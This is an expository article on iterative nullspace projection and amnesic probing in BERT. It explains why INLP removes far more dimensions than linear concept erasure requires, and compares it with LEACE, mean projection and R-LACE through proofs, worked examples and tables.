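# Overremoval and collateral damage in iterative nullspace projection

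## What are iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing?

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a method for deleting a chosen piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors that a neural network computes internally. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove gender from word vectors and text classifiers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used INLP to delete grammatical properties from a language model and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting words. They called this procedure amnesic probing, and took the drop in performance as a sign of how much the model had been using each property. This interpretation is valid only if INLP deletes the property and little else.

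### Representations and probes

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model published in 2019, to fill in hidden words in English text. BERT splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token, called the token's *representation*. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, this vector consists of 768 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so if the vector for "ran" encodes that the word is a verb, that information may well be spread across many of the 768 numbers and mixed with other information.

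Researchers look for such records with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier they train to predict a property from the representations while the model stays frozen. A probe for 12 parts of speech has a weight matrix W with 12 rows of 768 weights, one row per class. To classify a token, the probe takes the dot product of each row with the representation (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), adds a constant for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. Each row is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and its dot product with the representation depends only on how far the representation extends along that direction.

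When a probe does well on tokens outside its training data, the property is decodable, but the model does not necessarily use it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no part in the training. A high score therefore shows a correlation between the representation and the property, but not whether any later computation in the model depends on the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech.

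Experiments support this worry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. The distinction between available and used information is now widely accepted, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established. Testing whether a model uses information requires intervening in the model and seeing what changes.

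### Projection, nullspace and rank

The intervention in INLP is a projection. For example, points in a room might each have coordinates (x, y, z) for east, north and up. Half the points are red and half are blue, and the red ones are higher. A linear classifier with the weight vector w = (0, 0, 1) can tell the colours apart by height alone. The projection moves every point straight down to the floor, so that (x, y, z) becomes (x, y, 0), and the classifier then gives them all the same score.

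The floor is the *nullspace* of w: the set of all vectors v for which w·v = 0. The vertical line along w is its *row space*. Dropping the points to the floor is an orthogonal *projection* onto the nullspace, and the same operation works for a weight vector that points in any direction. The matrix that carries it out is

P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are. In words: measure how far a vector extends along w, and subtract that much of w. With w = (1, 0, 1), the point (3, 2, 1) has the dot product 4 with w. Since w has squared length 2, the projection subtracts w twice and arrives at (1, 2, −1), whose dot product with w is zero. The result is still a list of three numbers. A projected BERT representation likewise still has 768 entries, so the rest of the model can take it as input without any change to its architecture.

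*Rank* is the number of independent dimensions that a set of vectors occupies. The cloud in the room has rank 3, and its shadow on the floor has rank 2. Projecting out north as well leaves a line, which has rank 1. But a projection does not always reduce rank. Once up and north are gone, projecting out the diagonal between them changes nothing, because no point extends in that direction any more. The number of directions removed can therefore exceed the rank that the representations lose. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) caution in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that rank does not directly measure how much information the vectors hold. Rank counts all dimensions equally, though some matter far more to a model than others.

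An orthogonal projection limits the change to each vector by moving it to the nearest point of the nullspace. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound on how far one such step can distort distances. For a weight vector w of length 1, the distance between two points shrinks by at most the difference between their positions along w, so two points at the same height stay exactly as far apart as before. The bound allows the loss of any difference along w, whatever that difference means. If height in the room represented temperature as well as colour, dropping the points to the floor would erase both.

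### The INLP algorithm

Projecting out the direction one probe finds rarely removes all the information about a label. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example. Suppose a representation stores a yes-or-no label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe can no longer predict the label, but a new probe trained on the projected vectors recovers it perfectly from the second coordinate.

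INLP therefore repeats the operation. Its goal is *linear guarding*, the state in which no linear classifier can predict the property better than a guesser who always names the commonest class. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a set of representations with their labels and train a linear classifier W₀ to predict the labels. Elazar and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.
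2. Compute the projection onto the nullspace of W₀, the set of vectors x with W₀x = 0, and apply it to all the representations. With several classes, this removes every direction that the rows of W₀ span.
3. Train a new classifier W₁ on the projected representations. The directions that W₀ relied on are gone, so W₁ has to find others.
4. Project onto the nullspace of W₁ as well, and continue until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing the commonest class.

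In the published algorithm, the user chooses the number of rounds. For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues ran it until the last classifier came within one percentage point of majority-class accuracy on held-out development data. In their data, the most common of the 12 coarse parts of speech covers 31.76% of tokens, so the loop ends when a newly trained probe scores about 32.8% or less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe a limit of 20 rounds in the same set-up, so a run can also end by reaching that limit. The loop checks the probe's accuracy on the target property but not what else the projections have removed.

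The final output is a single matrix, the product of all the projections in order. A product of projections is not always a projection. In a plane, for example, projecting onto the horizontal axis and then onto a line at 45 degrees halves a vector on that line, and repeating the operation halves it again, whereas repeating a projection changes nothing. The product is a projection when the directions from different rounds are perpendicular. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that they are, for a property with two classes, if the training loss is convex, the new classifier starts from the zero vector, and the training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example.

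When a linear model is trained, each update adds a multiple of a training vector to its weights, so a classifier that starts at zero is always a weighted sum of training vectors. In the second round, all of those vectors lie in the nullspace of the first classifier w₁, and so does any weighted sum of them. The second classifier w₂ therefore lies in that nullspace too, which means that w₁·w₂ = 0.

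With w₁ and w₂ scaled to length 1, multiplying out the two projections gives

P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

because the remaining term contains the factor w₂ᵀw₁, which is zero. The order of the two projections makes no difference, so applying the product twice amounts to applying P₁ twice and P₂ twice, and each of those equals applying it once. The product is a projection onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, the vectors that score zero on both classifiers. The same argument extends to any number of rounds.

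In practice the three conditions may fail, and long chains of matrix products accumulate rounding errors. The INLP code avoids both problems with a formula from Adi Ben-Israel. It adds up the projections onto the classifiers' row spaces and takes the nullspace of the sum, which equals the intersection of the individual nullspaces whether or not the classifiers are perpendicular. Projecting onto that intersection may still remove more dimensions than necessary. The lemma rules out a second round that repeats the first, but it doesn't limit how many rounds will run before the stopping rule is met.

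### The amnesic probing design

Elazar and colleagues start from the idea that if a model uses a property to do its task, removing the property should make it worse at the task. If the removal has little or no effect, the property was probably not important to how the model does the task.

They applied this to BERT-base. In the main experiments, they treated the whole stack of layers as an encoder that produces a representation for each token, and they studied the output layer, which turns each representation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. INLP edits the representation before it reaches the output layer. In further experiments, they edited the vectors at an earlier layer and ran the remaining layers on the result.

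They studied six properties:

- coarse part of speech (c-pos), with 12 classes such as noun, verb and determiner
- fine part of speech (f-pos), with 45 classes
- syntactic dependency label (dep), the grammatical relation that ties a word to the word it depends on, with 41 classes
- named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and the like, with 19 classes
- whether a phrase starts at the token, with two classes
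- whether a phrase ends there, also with two classes.

The labels for the first three came from the English Universal Dependencies treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, and those for the other three came from the OntoNotes corpus. The training data were 100,000 randomly chosen tokens.

The design has two outcome measures. Word-prediction accuracy is the percentage of tokens for which the model's top guess is the correct word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit. If p(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and q(w) is its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the probability of the correct word drops from 0.9 to 0.4 but is still the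 highest, accuracy stays the same but the divergence is greater than zero.

Elazar and colleagues ran the experiments in two settings. In the *non-masked* setting, BERT receives the full sentence and only has to reproduce a word it can see. Most probing studies use representations of this kind. In the *masked* setting, a placeholder replaces the word, and BERT must infer the word from its context, as it mostly did in training. The masked task is much harder, and BERT may use different information in the two settings, so INLP learns a separate projection for each.

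The measurement has two controls. The random-direction control removes the same number of randomly drawn directions to show how much damage removal does by itself. The gold-label control, also called selectivity, gives the true property labels back to the edited model, retrains its output layer, and checks whether performance returns.

### What the inference depends on

Suppose that accuracy falls by 20 points after INLP removes part of speech. Some of the fall may come from losing part of speech, some from losing other information that lay along the same directions, and some from losing directions that INLP did not need to remove for linear guarding. Amnesic probing measures only the total fall. *Overremoval* is the removal of more rank than linear guarding requires. *Collateral damage* is any loss of information or performance that is not due to losing the target concept. Overremoval is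 one source of collateral damage, but even the smallest sufficient projection erases whatever else shares its directions.

Elazar and colleagues included the controls because they knew of this difficulty. They also warned that INLP removes only linearly present information, that its classifiers can use any feature that correlates with the labels, and that causal interpretations of the results require caution. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues make the stronger claim that the method's effectiveness depends entirely on the quality of the removal. They compare INLP with two successors, mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Mean projection uses a single projection to remove the directions along which the class means differ. LEACE provably makes the smallest affine edit, in mean squared distance, that achieves linear guarding.

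These alternatives have not displaced the original. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2024 that mention neither LEACE nor mean projection, and found 125 that cite INLP and 59 that cite amnesic probing. These counts overstate how many people still run the method, since some papers cite it without using it, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that some do use INLP. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, including Elazar, recommend amnesic probing or activation patching (swapping parts of the representations between inputs) to test whether a model depends on what a probe finds. They also state the assumption that removal is surgical and warn that imperfect erasure confounds the causal claim.

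*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites amnesic probing as a way to address the gap between what can be decoded from a representation and what the model uses. Jiang recommends replacing experiments that delete a single probe direction with INLP, together with random subspaces of the same dimension. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) apply INLP to a table of benchmark scores rather than to representations. They too stop when the classifier no longer does better than always predicting the majority class.

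## How many dimensions does a concept need, and how many does INLP remove?

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that representations linearly guard a property exactly when all its classes have the same mean vector. For part of speech, this means that nouns, verbs, determiners and so on must all have the same mean. Erasing a property with k classes therefore requires removing at most k − 1 dimensions. That is 11 for the 12 coarse parts of speech, whereas INLP removes about 200.

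### Why linear guarding requires equal means

Belrose and colleagues define linear guarding in terms of loss, which a classifier is trained to minimise. A linear predictor scores the classes as a probe does, with b + Wx for a representation x. A constant predictor ignores x and gives every token the same scores b. The representations guard the property if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines are convex.

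Suppose first that all classes have the same mean, u, and take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the nouns is at least the loss at the average noun score. That average score equals the score of the mean noun vector, b + Wu, because the predictor is linear. The same holds for every other class, so the predictor's overall loss is at least as high as that of a constant predictor that gives b + Wu to every token. Equal class means therefore guarantee linear guarding.

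For the other direction, suppose that the mean of class i, written uᵢ, differs from the mean of all tokens, u. It is enough to find one convex loss for which a linear predictor beats the constant. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, will do. Under this loss, the best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. Start from that predictor, with all the weights in W at zero, and ask how the loss changes when the weights for class i move. The gradient is the average of (pᵢ − zᵢ)x, where zᵢ is 1 for tokens of class i and 0 for all others. This average equals

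pᵢu − pᵢuᵢ = pᵢ(u − uᵢ).

If uᵢ differs from u, the gradient is not zero, and moving the weights slightly in the direction uᵢ − u lowers the loss. A linear predictor then does better than the best constant predictor, so the representations do not guard the property.

The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose class A has points at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line, and class B has points at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression minimizes its loss by ignoring position. Yet the rule "positive numbers are A" classifies six of the eight points correctly. A probe can therefore score above the majority-class baseline even where linear guarding in Belrose and colleagues' sense holds. Sampling also causes small discrepancies, because class means estimated from training tokens never exactly match those of new tokens.

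### From equal means to k − 1 dimensions

These edits are affine, meaning they multiply each representation by a matrix P and add a constant vector. Such an edit moves the class means just as it moves individual points, so P must map every difference uᵢ − u to zero for the means to coincide afterwards. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. They state it in terms of covariance, but the covariance between the representation and the indicator zᵢ is pᵢ(uᵢ − u), so the two versions are equivalent.

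There are k such differences, but they are not independent. The overall mean u is the average of the class means weighted by class frequency, and so

p₁(u₁ − u) + p₂(u₂ − u) + … + pₖ(uₖ − u) = 0.

The differences between the k class means span at most k − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. Projecting out the dimensions they span makes the means coincide, and no affine edit can achieve linear guarding while losing fewer. The minimum is therefore k − 1, or less if the class means happen to lie in a lower-dimensional space. This is one dimension for a two-class property, 11 for c-pos, 40 for dep and 44 for f-pos.

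This bound does not depend on the size of the representation or on the number of places where the model stores the property. In Jiang's example of a label stored twice, as (y, y), the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Projecting out the diagonal between them sends every point to the origin in one step, whereas INLP needed two rounds. The bound covers only linear traces, and a nonlinear classifier may still predict the property after the means coincide.

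### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection applies the theorem directly. For each class, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compute the direction

wᵢ = uᵢ − u₋ᵢ,

where u₋ᵢ is the mean of all tokens outside class i. This vector equals (uᵢ − u)/(1 − pᵢ), so it points the same way as the difference in the theorem. The method then projects out all the wᵢ at once. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the wᵢ, the projection is P = I − QQᵀ. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count one removed direction per class, hence 12 for c-pos, although only 11 of the 12 are independent. Nobody has to train a classifier or choose a number of rounds. The weak point is the mean itself, because a few extreme vectors in a small class can pull its mean, and with it the projection, in an unrepresentative direction.

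LEACE removes the same dimensions but changes the vectors less. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and *whiten* the data, that is, rescale and rotate it so that it varies equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. In the whitened space, find the part of each vector that lies along the differences between the class means.
3. Undo the whitening on that part and subtract the result from the original vector.

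The formula is r(x) = x − S⁺ΠS(x − u), where S is the whitening matrix, S⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened mean differences.

A two-coordinate example shows why LEACE uses whitening. The first coordinate, a, is randomly +1 or −1, independent of the label. The second is a + z, where the label z is also +1 or −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction to remove lies along the second coordinate. Mean projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves (a, 0), which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates and leaves (a, a), which is also independent of the label, but the mean squared distance is only 1. Both edits reduce the rank by one, but LEACE keeps more of the remaining variation.

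Earlier methods use orthogonal projections, which make the smallest change only when the target subspace is fixed in advance. Belrose and colleagues point out that linear guarding fixes only which directions the edit must send to zero, not which subspace the points end up in. LEACE chooses that subspace to minimise the change, and the resulting map is an oblique projection.

### How many directions INLP removes

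Elazar and colleagues reported how many directions INLP removed for each of their six properties. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on the same BERT model with 18 tags, using non-masked representations and editing one layer at a time. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it for dep, f-pos and c-pos, and also measured the rank of the representations before and after each edit. In table cells with two numbers, the first is for the non-masked setting and the second is for the masked setting.

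| Study | Property (classes) | Dimensions needed, at most | INLP, nominal directions | INLP, rank removed | LEACE, rank removed | Mean projection, rank removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | dep (41) | 40 | 738 / 820 | – | – | – |
| | f-pos (45) | 44 | 585 / 675 | – | – | – |
| | c-pos (12) | 11 | 264 / 240 | – | – | – |
| | named entity (19) | 18 | 133 / 95 | – | – | – |
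| | phrase start (2) | 1 | 36 / 35 | – | – | – |
| | phrase end (2) | 1 | 22 / 52 | – | – | – |
| Belrose and colleagues | part of speech (18) | 17 | 360 | – | 17 | – |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | dep (41) | 40 | 779 / 738 | 629 / 425 | 31 / 32 | 12 / 33 |
| | f-pos (45) | 44 | 765 / 900 | 617 / 440 | 34 / 34 | 16 / 37 |
| | c-pos (12) | 11 | 240 / 240 | 198 / 210 | 9 / 10 | −17 / 4 |

In the measured cases, INLP removes between 10 and 19 times as many dimensions as linear guarding requires. Removing c-pos eliminates a little over a quarter of the representations' original rank. In the non-masked setting, removing dep or f-pos eliminates more than four fifths of it, so the output layer must predict words from roughly 110 or 120 dimensions.

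The nominal counts also vary between runs. Dividing them by the number of classes gives the number of rounds. For non-masked f-pos, Elazar and colleagues needed 13 rounds and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 17, a gap of 180 nominal directions for the same property in the same model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance factors in INLP, such as the classifiers' initial weights. The labels and the class means determine how many dimensions mean projection and LEACE remove, so that number does not vary in this way.

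The 360 in Belrose and colleagues' experiment is 20 rounds times 18 tags, so it is a nominal count and an upper limit on the rank removed, although they describe it as a reduction in rank. Their INLP run had also not finished, because after 20 rounds a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the majority class.

### Why the nominal count differs from the rank removed

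Elazar and colleagues assumed that each round lowers the rank by the number of labels, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured smaller losses. In their 20 rounds on non-masked c-pos, the rank fell by about 10 per round instead of 12. The average was 33 instead of 41 for non-masked dep, and 22 instead of 45 for masked f-pos.

Part of the gap can arise within a single round. The classifiers for different labels are not independent, because a token that is a noun cannot also be another part of speech. In classifiers fitted by least squares, this makes the weight rows sum to exactly zero, so 12 rows span only 11 dimensions. The rows of support vector machines do not sum to exactly zero, but they can come close. A classifier for a rare label may also predict "no" for every token, with weights at or near zero, in which case its row adds one to the nominal count but removes nothing.

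A long INLP run can remove every dimension of the space. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 independent directions, so at least 52 of 820 removed directions must be redundant, as must at least 132 of 900. INLP seems to have removed everything in Elazar and colleagues' masked dep run, and they remark that it removed all the information. The control for that run used 820 random directions, which almost certainly span the whole space and leave only zero vectors. Word-prediction accuracy was 4.67% and KL divergence was 7.77 after both INLP and the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues obtained the same two numbers when they removed 900 random directions.

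A higher nominal count does not always mean a greater loss of rank, though. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments, masked f-pos has the largest nominal count, 900, but loses 440 in rank, while non-masked f-pos has a nominal count of 765 and loses 617. Nominal counts can therefore give the wrong answer about which of two INLP runs removed more rank. For the same reason, applying a ratio from the later study to Elazar and colleagues' other runs is not a reliable way to estimate the rank they removed.

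Properties with two classes need a different count. Elazar and colleagues write that the number of rounds is the number of directions divided by the number of classes. For the start of a phrase in the masked setting, this gives 35/2, or 17.5 rounds, which is impossible. The classifier is probably the reason. They used *LinearSVC*, a linear support vector machine from the Python library scikit-learn. Its documentation specifies one row of weights per class for three or more classes, but a single row for two classes, because one direction is enough to separate two groups. Each round then removes one direction, so the counts of 36, 22, 35 and 52 for the phrase boundaries are also the numbers of rounds. INLP therefore removed between 22 and 52 directions for properties that need one.

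The 20-round limit that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe cannot have applied to all of the original runs, since the phrase-boundary runs exceeded it and non-masked c-pos took 22 rounds. In their own experiments, c-pos in both settings and masked f-pos stopped at exactly 20.

### What the rank measurements can show

In the table, the measured rank for non-masked c-pos rises by 17 after mean projection. Multiplying a set of vectors by a matrix can never increase its true rank, so the increase must come from the way the software estimates rank. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say they have no clear answer, and suggest that the projection may have removed noise and so uncovered independent columns.

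They computed rank with NumPy, the Python numerical library. The function first finds the *singular values* of the data, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Because of rounding errors, an empty axis rarely has a singular value of exactly zero, so the function counts only the axes whose singular values exceed a cut-off. By default, the cut-off is the largest singular value, times the longer side of the data matrix, times the relative precision of the number format. The test set had 47,095 tokens, so if the vectors were stored as 32-bit numbers, the cut-off would have been about 0.56% of the largest singular value.

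The cut-off depends on the largest singular value, so it can move when an edit changes the data. For example, if four axes have singular values of 1000, 300, 4 and 3, a cut-off at 0.5% of the largest is 5, and the measured rank is 2. Projecting out the first axis lowers the cut-off to 1.5. All three remaining axes now exceed it, so the measured rank rises to 3 even though the data have lost a dimension.

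The other measurements fit this explanation. Before any edit, the measured rank was 739 in the non-masked setting and 760 in the masked setting. Subtracting the reported changes for mean projection gives the remaining rank, which in both settings is 756 for c-pos, 727 for dep and 723 for f-pos. Each of these equals 768 minus the number of classes, k. Mean projection thus removed the k − 1 dimensions its formula predicts, to within one dimension, and the measured starting ranks were too low. The one extra dimension could be a rounding effect or an axis that was almost empty from the start.

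A difference of a few dozen in these measurements therefore means little. LEACE's 9, 31 and 34 are not evidence that it removes less than mean projection, and the theorem is a better guide to both methods than the measured ranks. INLP's losses are too large for the error to matter much. Counting from 768 instead of 739 would raise the loss from 198 to 227 for non-masked c-pos and from 629 to 658 for dep.

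### Binary gender

The contrast is sharpest for two-class properties, where one dimension is enough. Researchers found this experimentally before the equal-means theorem. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property from projected vectors while adjusting the projection to maximize the classifier's loss. The user fixes in advance how many dimensions the projection may remove, ideally the smallest number that works.

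Orthogonal projection matrices are hard to optimise over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches the larger set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, which contains all such averages. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that changes the matrix to worsen the classifier's performance. After each change to the matrix, it replaces the result with the nearest matrix in the set.

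Ravfogel and colleagues tested R-LACE on short biographies of people in various professions. They represented each biography by a single vector from BERT's last layer and reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions before removing gender. A linear classifier could initially predict gender with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE removed one dimension, accuracy fell to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Removing one direction with INLP left accuracy at 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 rounds to reach the same level as R-LACE. With two classes, each round removes one direction, so INLP removed about a third of the 300 dimensions.

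R-LACE also works on images and on concepts other than gender. On greyscale photographs of faces, of 2,500 pixels each, removing one dimension was enough to bring the accuracy of a linear classifier for glasses, smiles, beards or hats to within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class.

Word vectors show a similar gap. *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post by one of the method's developers, describes removing gender from GloVe vectors, an older representation that gives each word one fixed vector. Accuracy at predicting gender fell to 86% after the first learned direction was removed and reached chance only after 35. R-LACE again needed to remove only one. INLP's developers had taken the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies many directions, but the 2022 experiments, run by a group that included several of them, contradict this. The theorem shows that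 one direction must be enough for a property with two classes, because a single line passes through both class means.

The number of rounds in a released INLP projection may reflect the user's settings more than the concept. The INLP code repository, *nullspace_projection* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), provides a ready-made gender projection for BERT-base whose file name records 300 rounds. Elazar and colleagues also fixed the number of rounds when they tested whether BERT uses the distinction between nouns and all other words, or between determiners and all other words. They ran INLP for 60 rounds on each distinction, although one direction would have been enough for a two-class property.

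## Why does INLP remove more than the concept needs?

INLP projects out the direction that best predicts a concept, but removing that direction usually doesn't hide the concept. A good predictor gives little weight to directions in which the representations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. If the class means also differ along those noisy directions, much of the difference survives the projection, and the next probe can use it.

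### Predicting a concept and hiding it

For a property with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class means. By the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, an orthogonal projection achieves linear guarding only if the directions it removes span δ. A least-squares probe, which minimises the squared error between its scores and the labels, uses a different direction. Its weights are proportional to

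w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations within each class. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just divides each entry of δ by the variance of that coordinate. The overall covariance, which also includes the distance between the two means, gives a vector of a different length but the same direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 of the R-LACE paper that INLP eventually makes linear regression fail but may remove more dimensions than necessary. Let X be the matrix of representations, one per row, and y the list of labels, both centred on zero. The best single direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations and the label, which is parallel to δ when there are two classes. After it is removed, no linear regression can do better than predicting the average label for every example. INLP's first probe instead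 has the weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ generally turns the vector away from Xᵀy.

The two directions coincide when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ changes only its length. This is always true when the representations vary equally in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two directions are strongly correlated unless the variation within classes is extremely uneven.

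INLP is optimal for *Rayleigh quotient* losses, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2. These losses score a direction θ by a ratio θᵀAθ / θᵀθ for some symmetric matrix A. The best direction is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular, projecting out the best one leaves the others unchanged, and the next round finds the second best. Removing k directions one at a time therefore gives the same result as choosing the best k together.

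Partial least squares, an older regression method, belongs to this family. It finds the unit-length direction along which the representations have the greatest covariance with the label, which is Xᵀy scaled to length 1. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al.) compares INLP to partial least squares and calls the latter less suited to classification because it maximises covariance. That criticism is fair for prediction, since covariance takes no account of noise, but maximising covariance gives the right direction for erasure.

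### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions in a plane, with means at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so δ = (4, 2). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 25 and 1. A classifier that uses a single direction then has an accuracy of Φ(s/2), where s is the distance between the means along that direction divided by the standard deviation within a class along it, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

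The means are 4 apart on the first coordinate, but the standard deviation there is 5, so s is only 0.8. On the second coordinate they are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1, so s is 2. The probe accordingly relies almost entirely on the second coordinate:

w = (4/25, 2/1) = (0.16, 2).

Along w, s² = 4²/25 + 2²/1 = 4.64, so s is about 2.15 and the accuracy is Φ(1.08), or 86%.

The first round of INLP projects every point onto the line perpendicular to w, whose direction is (25, −2). On this line, the means are still 96/√629 = 3.83 apart and the standard deviation is 4.98, so s is 0.77 and a new probe reaches 65% accuracy. The second round removes the only direction left, so every point lands on the origin.

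Removing δ instead leaves one dimension, the line in the direction (1, −2). The distance between the class means along this line is proportional to 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0. Both classes have the same mean and the same variance, 5.8, so no classifier of any kind can do better than 50%.

| Direction removed | Accuracy using that direction alone | Best accuracy after removing it | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
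| w = (0.16, 2), INLP's first round | 86% | 65% | 1 |
| δ = (4, 2) | 69% | 50% | 1 |
| Both directions, after INLP's second round | – | 50% | 0 |

On its own, δ is a much worse predictor than w, but removing it hides the classes completely.

LEACE shows that INLP's first probe is useful if the edit moves the points in a different direction. For two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − u) / (wᵀδ),

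where u is the overall mean. LEACE scores each point with the same w as INLP, then moves the point along δ instead of along w. In the example both methods put the points on the same line, the one in the direction (25, −2). INLP moves them there by the shortest route and leaves the means 3.83 apart. LEACE slides them along δ, so that the means meet at the origin and a linear probe is left with 50%.

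Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also brings the probe closer to δ. For least squares, it amounts to adding the same constant to every variance. Adding 100 to both variances in the example turns the probe so far towards δ that one round of INLP leaves only 53% accuracy. However, it also lowers the probe's own accuracy from 86% to 70%.

### Why the rounds multiply

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Suppose INLP has already removed some directions, and let P be the projection onto what is left. The next least-squares probe w lies in the remaining space and satisfies PΣw = Pδ. In other words, Σw equals δ except for some vector v in the removed span, so

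w = Σ⁻¹δ − Σ⁻¹v.

After the first round, the removed span consists of the multiples of Σ⁻¹δ. Then Σ⁻¹v is a multiple of Σ⁻²δ, and the second probe is a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ. Continuing in this way, j rounds remove the span of

Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ʲδ.

INLP achieves linear guarding only when some combination of these vectors equals δ. To see when that happens, choose axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. On an axis with variance λ, each further factor of Σ⁻¹ divides the entry of δ by λ. A combination with coefficients c₁ to cⱼ therefore reproduces δ only if

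c₁/λ + c₂/λ² + … + cⱼ/λʲ = 1

on every axis where δ has a component. This is a polynomial equation of degree j in 1/λ, so at most j different variances can satisfy it. If δ has components along axes with m distinct variances, INLP needs exactly m rounds. The example has two variances, 25 and 1, and needs two rounds. If both variances were 25, one round would do.

Storing a property in several places does not by itself require several rounds. In Jiang's example of a label stored twice, as (y, y), the probe happened to use only the first copy. The least-squares probe with the smallest weights uses both copies equally, and projecting out its direction removes the label in one round. If one copy is noisier, the probe gives the cleaner copy more weight, and a second round is needed.

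With k classes, the argument applies to all the mean differences together, and each round removes up to k − 1 dimensions. For c-pos, 20 rounds would remove up to 220 dimensions, not far from the 198 and 210 that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured.

The derivation assumes an idealised setting, with a least-squares probe, exact means and covariances, and a loop that stops only when nothing of δ remains. BERT's 768 variances are almost certainly all different, and δ probably has at least a small component along nearly every axis. If these assumptions held, the derivation implies that INLP would empty the whole space. Real runs can stop sooner because the stopping rule allows a probe that is slightly better than guessing. The derivation therefore explains why INLP needs many rounds, but not how many.

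### The same concept in different coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of INLP rounds can change while the concept stays the same. They take two independent standard normal variables, a signal S and a noise variable N, and let the label be the sign of S. The representation is (S + aN, N), where a is a constant. Changing a mixes the coordinates differently but loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S.

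If a is zero, the least-squares probe uses only the first coordinate, and INLP finishes in one round. For every other value of a, INLP takes two rounds and removes both dimensions. The second coordinate contains no information about the label, but the probe uses it to cancel the noise in the first, so the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −a). Projecting out that direction leaves a mixture of S and N that still correlates with the label. For a = 1, a new probe would predict the label correctly about 65% of the time. Removing only the first coordinate would have kept one dimension, containing only noise.

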